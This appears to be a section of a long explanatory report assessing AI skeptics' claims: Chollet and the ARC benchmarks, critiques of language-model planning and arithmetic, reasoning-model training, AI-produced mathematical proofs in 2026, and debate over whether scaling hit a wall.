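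*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this definition of intelligence may be too narrow, in which case ARC would only measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else.

### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

Chollet's doubts about AI risk predate ARC. Many AI risk proponents fear an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Chollet predicted in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that such a system would soon stagnate, and he made the case at length in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI risk proponent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*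 (2017).

Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialized, so that a human brain is good at being human and an octopus's brain is good at being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the human specialty is broad enough to have put people on the Moon. Chollet also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the cleverest people have nearly the same brain as everyone else, so they are no better a guide to a different kind of mind than the cleverest chimpanzee is to people.

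Chollet's argument from bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. He thought science advances at a steady pace despite gaining ever more researchers and better tools, because each improvement runs into some other limit. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent pace of science but blamed human bureaucracy, which a single AI system wouldn't have. He added that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks.

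Chollet doesn't seem to have made ARC a condition for concern. He presented it as a target for researchers, and the worry he described in 2018 was that companies and governments would use AI to manipulate people. The ARC results weaken one premise of his 2017 essay, that the AI of the day was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", but they don't affect its argument from bottlenecks.

### The scores

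Programs did poorly on ARC for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, and language models did worse. In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and offers large prizes.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the original (now called ARC-AGI-1) but uses rules with several steps. People take about five minutes over a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds before. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

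(human moves / AI moves)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1 percent.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Early version of o3 | 75.7% | $20–30 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The same, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
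| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | about $475 |
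| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | about $340 |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 100% | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the December 2026 results, four contest teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the mark ARC Prize had set for its grand prize.

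AI models beat ARC-AGI-3 faster than the other ARC tests. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. About four months later, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on what it could remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained about this setup in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history.

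ARC Prize reports both kinds of score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and promises to keep doing so. It still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, where the best score is 81.2 percent. But in March it had planned to keep additions to that setup off its official leaderboard, so in this case it changed the rules in the machines' favor.

The ARC puzzles are harder for many people than the slogan "easy for humans" suggests. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, but when researchers at New York University gave the public evaluation puzzles to a large online sample, the average was about 64 percent. ARC Prize says people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, but many individuals would score much lower.

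Counting moves gives a fairer comparison. With its memory features on, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, and it acknowledged that Astra did not. People still cost less than Astra. They received about $13 per game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

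ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for the contest and half for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers and so might leak the contents. Only the hidden games give a meaningful score, because a program can get 100 percent on the public ones by replaying a person's moves. Extra software that researchers had designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

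### Do models find the intended rule?

Hidden puzzles stop a model from memorizing answers, but not from practicing on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that such practice might beat ARC and that he would still call it memorization. ARC Prize later found signs of it. ARC's data represents each color as a number, and testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers, without mentioning ARC. The model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that ARC data was well represented in the model and that practice had probably inflated scores on both earlier tests. Chollet raised this objection before models passed the tests, and there is some evidence for it, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the scores came from practice.

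Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is also a risk skeptic. She argued alongside LeCun in a 2023 public debate that AI is not an existential threat. Mitchell has studied a different shortcut, solving puzzles without understanding the ideas behind them. In 2023 she, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard published ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles that are easier than ARC's. They are sorted into 16 groups, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Someone who understands the idea should solve most of its group. People averaged 91 percent, the best program from the 2020 contest 52 percent and GPT-4 19 percent.

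By 2025 that gap had closed. Mitchell, Claas Beger and other colleagues gave the puzzles to newer models, including o3, and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When o3 received the grids as text, it got about three-quarters of them right, roughly as many as people did. But its stated rules relied on accidental features of the examples considerably more often than people's did. For example, the answer to a puzzle might always be the shape on top, which also happens to contain the most cells. A solver who looks for the most cells would get the right grid without the intended idea, but would fail on a grid where a lower shape has more cells.

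A defender of the models could reply that a handful of examples always fits several rules, and that rows of numbers give a model no reason to prefer the rule that is obvious in a picture. The rule a model states may also differ from whatever produced its answer. When the same study presented the puzzles as images, the models' scores dropped sharply, though they often described the intended rule and then failed to draw the grid. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the ideas when they worked from images, after overstating it when they worked from numbers.

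*PotARCin* (2026) provides a better check by testing whether a model that has found a rule can reuse it on closely related versions of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Shortcuts are also a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3 scores, because a player who misunderstands a game soon gets stuck and the hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones.

### Did the goalposts move?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3's result, but work on it had begun before that result. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he intended to keep adding puzzles. By his account, work on the second version began in 2022, and ARC Prize described it in a report published about two weeks before the o3 announcement.

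The 2019 paper also anticipated the third version, ARC-AGI-3. Chollet listed ARC's fixed format as a weakness and suggested letting the solver interact with a puzzle and scoring it on how much feedback it needed. ARC Prize was running a preview of ARC-AGI-3 by the summer of 2025, when the best models solved less than a fifth of ARC-AGI-2. That December, ARC Prize still described ARC-AGI-2 as undefeated.

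Chollet did lower his expectations of what a pass would mean, but he did so before o3 passed. In 2019 he thought a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, with a scope "close to that of human cognition". He called this highly speculative and said that shortcuts might prove it wrong. When o3 passed, he wrote that ARC was not an acid test for AGI and that ARC Prize had said so dozens of times that year.

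In the June 2024 interview, Chollet also said that to change his mind about language models, he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model handled something truly new to it. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* describes the host's pleasure that a skeptic had committed to a standard instead of changing it.

Six months later Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He didn't think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

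Chollet kept part of his original claim by distinguishing o3 from ordinary language models, which, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026. This distinction supports his claim less than it seems to, because reasoning models like o3 are still language models, and anyone who had concluded in early 2024 that language models were a dead end would have been badly misled.

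A series of tests is therefore different from moving the goalposts if the designer announces the next test early and admits that machines passed the last one. But a series with no end could postpone recognition of AGI forever. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". That is reasonable for researchers looking for the next problem to solve, but it gives no one else a way to tell when AGI has arrived.

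In December 2024, Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This rule is hard to apply, since people may fail to think of such a task only because they haven't looked hard enough. It does exclude new tests that ordinary people also find hard.

That restriction will be harder to meet in ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027. When ARC Prize announced Astra's result in September 2026, it was still exploring what the test should measure, and it mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, the process Chollet had expected to fizzle out. By December, according to Faisal, it had settled on tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas on demand. Unless ARC Prize finds tasks of this kind that ordinary people can do easily, a low AI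 score would not show, by Chollet's rule, that AGI is still to come.

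## Claims that language models cannot reason or do mathematics

Before o3 appeared, Chollet thought that language models mostly applied memorized patterns. Other researchers said much the same about planning and mathematics. They tested this by taking problems that models could solve and changing them in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who can reason, such as renaming the objects or adding an irrelevant detail. Models that had done well on the original problems often failed on the changed ones. Newer models are far better at planning, and in 2026 AI settled mathematical questions that had been open for generations.

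### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made the strongest form of the claim. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that a language model can't make or check a plan by itself. They said it does "approximate retrieval", assembling something that resembles the plans in its training data without working out whether each step is possible. They also argued from computing time. A model does a fixed amount of work for each token it produces, but some questions of logic take far longer to settle than others, so a model that immediately answers yes or no can't be working the answer out.

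Their main evidence came from a benchmark they introduced in *PlanBench* (2022). Its best-known problems are the block-stacking puzzles that o1-preview later attempted. If block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A, a correct plan is to lift A off B, put it on the table, pick up B and place it on A. A disguised version keeps the rules but uses misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The new wording makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but one of the 600 disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

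Kambhampati and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. The model was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colorings and ended up with wrong ones. The researchers recommended pairing the model with a separate program that checks its plans against the rules and rejects faulty ones.

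OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and it solved nearly all of the undisguised problems and about half of the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved only 62.6 percent of the undisguised problems. A conventional planner solved every problem in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took more than a minute on the disguised ones and got many of them wrong. The group's next paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1-preview's accuracy dropped quickly on harder stacking problems.

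Later models have closed most of the gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports a test on 360 newly written problems in which a program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini stayed competitive when the names in the problems were disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised. Adding the outside help that Kambhampati's group considered essential changed that average by only a tenth of a point. It helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, so recent models differ in how well they plan alone.

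### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, applied the same idea to school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test, which they gave to 25 models.

Changing the names in the questions made little difference to the scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

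Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much one model's score varied between versions of the exam, by 12 to 15 points in some cases. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a pupil has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the names and numbers. The pupil's score on a 100-question exam will typically be off by

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 exams will usually be about 18 points apart. So variation of this size shows that the models make slips, but not that they can't reason.

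In the best-known part of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a useless detail to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, and giving the models solved examples of the same kind barely helped. The researchers suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data, in which every number in a problem usually matters.

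Pupils learn the same habit, and some would probably subtract the kiwis too. The paper reported no human scores, so it can't show that the mistake distinguishes models from people. The largest drop was in a small model's score, while o1-preview's fell 17.5 percent. That is still a bad result on problems this easy, but it suggests that the weakness was shrinking as models improved.

### The Tower of Hanoi

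In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, turned to reasoning models. For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) they used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two disks take three moves: the small one goes to the spare peg, the large one to the target, and the small one on top of it. In general, N disks take

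2ᴺ − 1 moves,

which is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both scored zero on large puzzles, which in the Tower of Hanoi meant around ten disks. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can handle somewhat larger puzzles before failing but have the same basic limits as other models.

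The main reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came out within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. Lawsen later said that he meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections are sound. First, the original test required models to type out every move. At about ten tokens a move, fifteen disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce. In the reply's own test, models instead had to write a short program that prints the moves, and they wrote one that worked. Second, one of the four puzzles involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models still scored zero for not solving those versions.

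Output length can't explain the failures at ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens. A low rate of error might. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

- eight disks: 0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 77 percent
- ten disks: 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36 percent
- twelve disks: 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 2 percent.

The model is no worse at any single move, even though this looks like a sudden collapse. A defender of the paper could answer that a good reasoner checks its work, and that models broke the rules of some solvable river-crossing puzzles within a few moves. The paper found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but "illusion" was too strong a word for it.

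### How developers trained models to reason

Kambhampati's argument about computing time applies to a model that answers immediately. A model that first writes out intermediate steps does more computing on harder problems and can refer back to what it has written. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested this by turning off GPT-5.2's reasoning. On three simple kinds of problem, including whether a route connects two points in a network, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, the model was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

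Kambhampati and colleagues found that asking ordinary language models to think step by step did little for their planning. So developers trained models to reason this way. They give an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

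The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version in January 2025. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the attempt's influence on the model is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58, so when successes are rare, each one changes the model more than a failure does. The training doesn't require worked solutions. DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent.

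The training also changes how models work. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models spend most of an answer carrying out a solution, while reasoning models repeatedly switch between exploring ideas and checking them. Kambhampati and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in early 2024, writing that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism from models unless developers trained them on corrections as well as correct answers.

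### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. (Gary Marcus later made translating written proofs into such a form one of the tasks in a public bet against AI.) One system, AlphaProof, combined a language model with Lean's checking, much as Kambhampati had recommended. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker.

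In 2026 AI moved on to research problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on October 6 it released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The release covered 372 of them, with full solutions to 63 percent and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Most of the results were general arguments, and only 21 percent were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases.

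On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits how irregular the prime numbers can be: a standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by more than a constant times

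√x × log x.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the work. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might fit together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

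Two weeks later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are topologically the same if continuous stretching can turn one into the other. They are smoothly the same if this can be done without creases or corners in either direction. The conjecture held that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. OpenAI's six papers of December 4 construct counterexamples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of the central result.

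These results are very hard to explain as approximate retrieval, because nobody had written proofs for the models to retrieve. If the phrase also covers new combinations of known methods, it describes how mathematicians work too, and the claim no longer predicts that models will fail at anything. A defender could still point to the help the models had. Lean checks proofs but doesn't come up with them, so it accounts for only part of the success. Human guidance mattered more in Alpöge's case, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

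### What the critics say about the newer models

Some researchers now treat the question as settled. Corrêa's paper says the latest models overturn the finding that language models can't plan, and *State over Tokens* (2025) calls the statement that language models can reason "unremarkable".

Kambhampati's group gave up part of its claim as soon as o1-preview came out, writing that the new model far surpassed any language model. But the group put o1-preview in a new category, "large reasoning models", and kept its verdict on language models. In 2025 Kambhampati argued that training on checked answers builds the checker's judgments into the model. He can fairly say that he had always stressed the need for a checker. But his distinction between language models and reasoning models has the same weakness as Chollet's for o3, because reasoning models are still language models.

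The Apple researchers responded to reasoning models with a second paper that tested them on bigger puzzles. This followed up an existing criterion, though it could look like moving the goalposts. GSM-Symbolic had already counted the ability to apply known steps to larger problems as part of logical reasoning, and it had tested o1-preview and found that it fell short.

Others accept the results but deny that they show reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) attributes recent advances to "elicited computation" and maintains that reasoning is not in the language model. There is evidence that the steps a model writes can be a poor guide to how it gets its answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) cites a finding that training on steps that make no logical sense can still improve performance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers from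 reasoning models on long counting tasks and found that in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the written reasoning. These findings are good reasons to distrust a model's account of its own thinking, but they don't show that it can't solve the problem, and the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what produced it.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asked whether the Riemann result was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". None of these critics had said that such a result would be. The Apple papers don't discuss catastrophe. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the rush to build AI agents was worrying because the agents couldn't plan, and acting without that ability is "a recipe for unpleasant consequences". The critics doubted the models' capabilities, and being wrong about that doesn't commit them to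 any view about extinction.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. They wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. A solution used to show that somebody had understood something new, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying it until students could learn it. The medallists fear that if AI produces many hurried solutions, nobody will be left to do that work, earlier mathematicians will not be credited, and students will lose the problems they learn on.

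The medallists concede in their first sentence that machines have solved great problems. Their appeal to a different aim for mathematics could look like moving the goalposts, but that aim is an old one. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding". Most of the signers had never said that a machine proving theorems would be a reason to fear for humanity, or that its failure to do so was a reason not to. The misalignment they describe is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, though they expect the rest of society to face similar problems.

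The tone changed more sharply after June, when another group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration. It told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and said that companies had strong commercial reasons to overstate what their products can do, The Next Web reports. Peter Scholze endorsed it and three months later signed the medallists' statement. The two are consistent, since a company can exaggerate and still have a machine that solves hard problems, but a policymaker who read only the declaration would have been badly prepared for developments that autumn.

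Not every mathematician shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026 and was not among the 25, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), though he too fears for the field. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value, but says what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, people took decades to complete the classification of finite simple groups, and it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

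The Riemann proof is a far more extreme case. Alpöge released only the code because, Torres reports, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

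## The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Besides collecting AI blunders, Gary Marcus made a claim about where deep learning was heading in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT came out. People have quoted the title back at him ever since.

### What Marcus wrote in 2022

Deep learning means training large neural networks to find patterns in data. Marcus thought it worked well when mistakes did little harm, as in tagging photos, but was too unreliable for driving or radiology. It often made mistakes on inputs that differed much from its training data. For example, a Tesla driving itself failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, and the human driver had to take over.

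AI companies hoped that larger models would solve this, but Marcus doubted it. Larger models predicted words better, but he didn't think that amounted to understanding them. He also thought the trend might end, as a similar trend in computer chips arguably had. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had already found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", which is more cautious than his title.

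Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and algebra that ordinary software runs on. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a video game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program that used only symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it paired neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves.

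He gave no date in the essay by which progress would stop, named no test that deep learning would always fail, and didn't mention catastrophic risk, so he stated no condition for concern there. But if AI is about to stop improving, nobody needs to plan for systems far more capable than today's, and some people reasoned that way in 2025.

### How scaling laws work

The companies' hopes rested on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their error in predicting text fell smoothly as computing increased:

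error = (k / computing)^α

Here k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the results. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05. Using ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. A second 11 percent reduction takes a hundred times the original amount. Later versions of the formula add a minimum error, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

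The law implies diminishing returns, so finding them doesn't refute it. A wall would mean that the error stopped falling however much computing a company added. The formula also doesn't specify what a model can do at each level of error, so Marcus was right to treat prediction and ability as separate questions.

### Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had leveled off. Marcus said that events had confirmed his view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall".

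OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at 30 times GPT-4o's price for input. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, compared with 129 for GPT-4o. But the reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, had scored 143, so training models to reason had improved on GPT-4o more than making the model larger had. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the index began rising faster in 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

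GPT-5 disappointed many more people in August 2025. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD, and users soon posted maps it had drawn with misspelled state names. The software that chose which version of the model should answer broke on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that weekend that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models performed similarly.

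Users were comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months old. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, just 2.5 points above OpenAI's previous best, o3-pro, but 24 points above the original GPT-4. That was a bigger gain than the 13 points between the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had spread the improvement over several releases, so no single one looked like a leap.

Sacks implied that a sudden takeoff would be cause for concern, since he treated the lack of one as evidence against the danger. GPT-5 was good evidence against a takeoff in 2025, but weak evidence about later years. A few months later, in January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, after which models could solve many harder coding problems.

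### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index works like a school exam board that has to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

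The best score rose most slowly after GPT-4, by less than 3 points between March 2023 and May 2024. Over the whole period, the best score among models without reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score overall has risen by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether this speed-up was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and tested how well each curve predicted the following months. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the models without reasoning.

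The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. Progress in other areas may have been slower. A point on the index, like a point of IQ, is not a fixed amount of ability.

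### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as t grows, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

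According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but any one model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models' time horizons crossed that range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the choice of tasks.

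The measure is also relevant to Marcus's complaint about reliability, because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. When METR required 80 percent success, Opus 4.5's horizon dropped to 27 minutes. METR's *Notes* add that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the most direct evidence about pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text before any further training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next, such as the word after "I really like", and averages the results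 over a long text.

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

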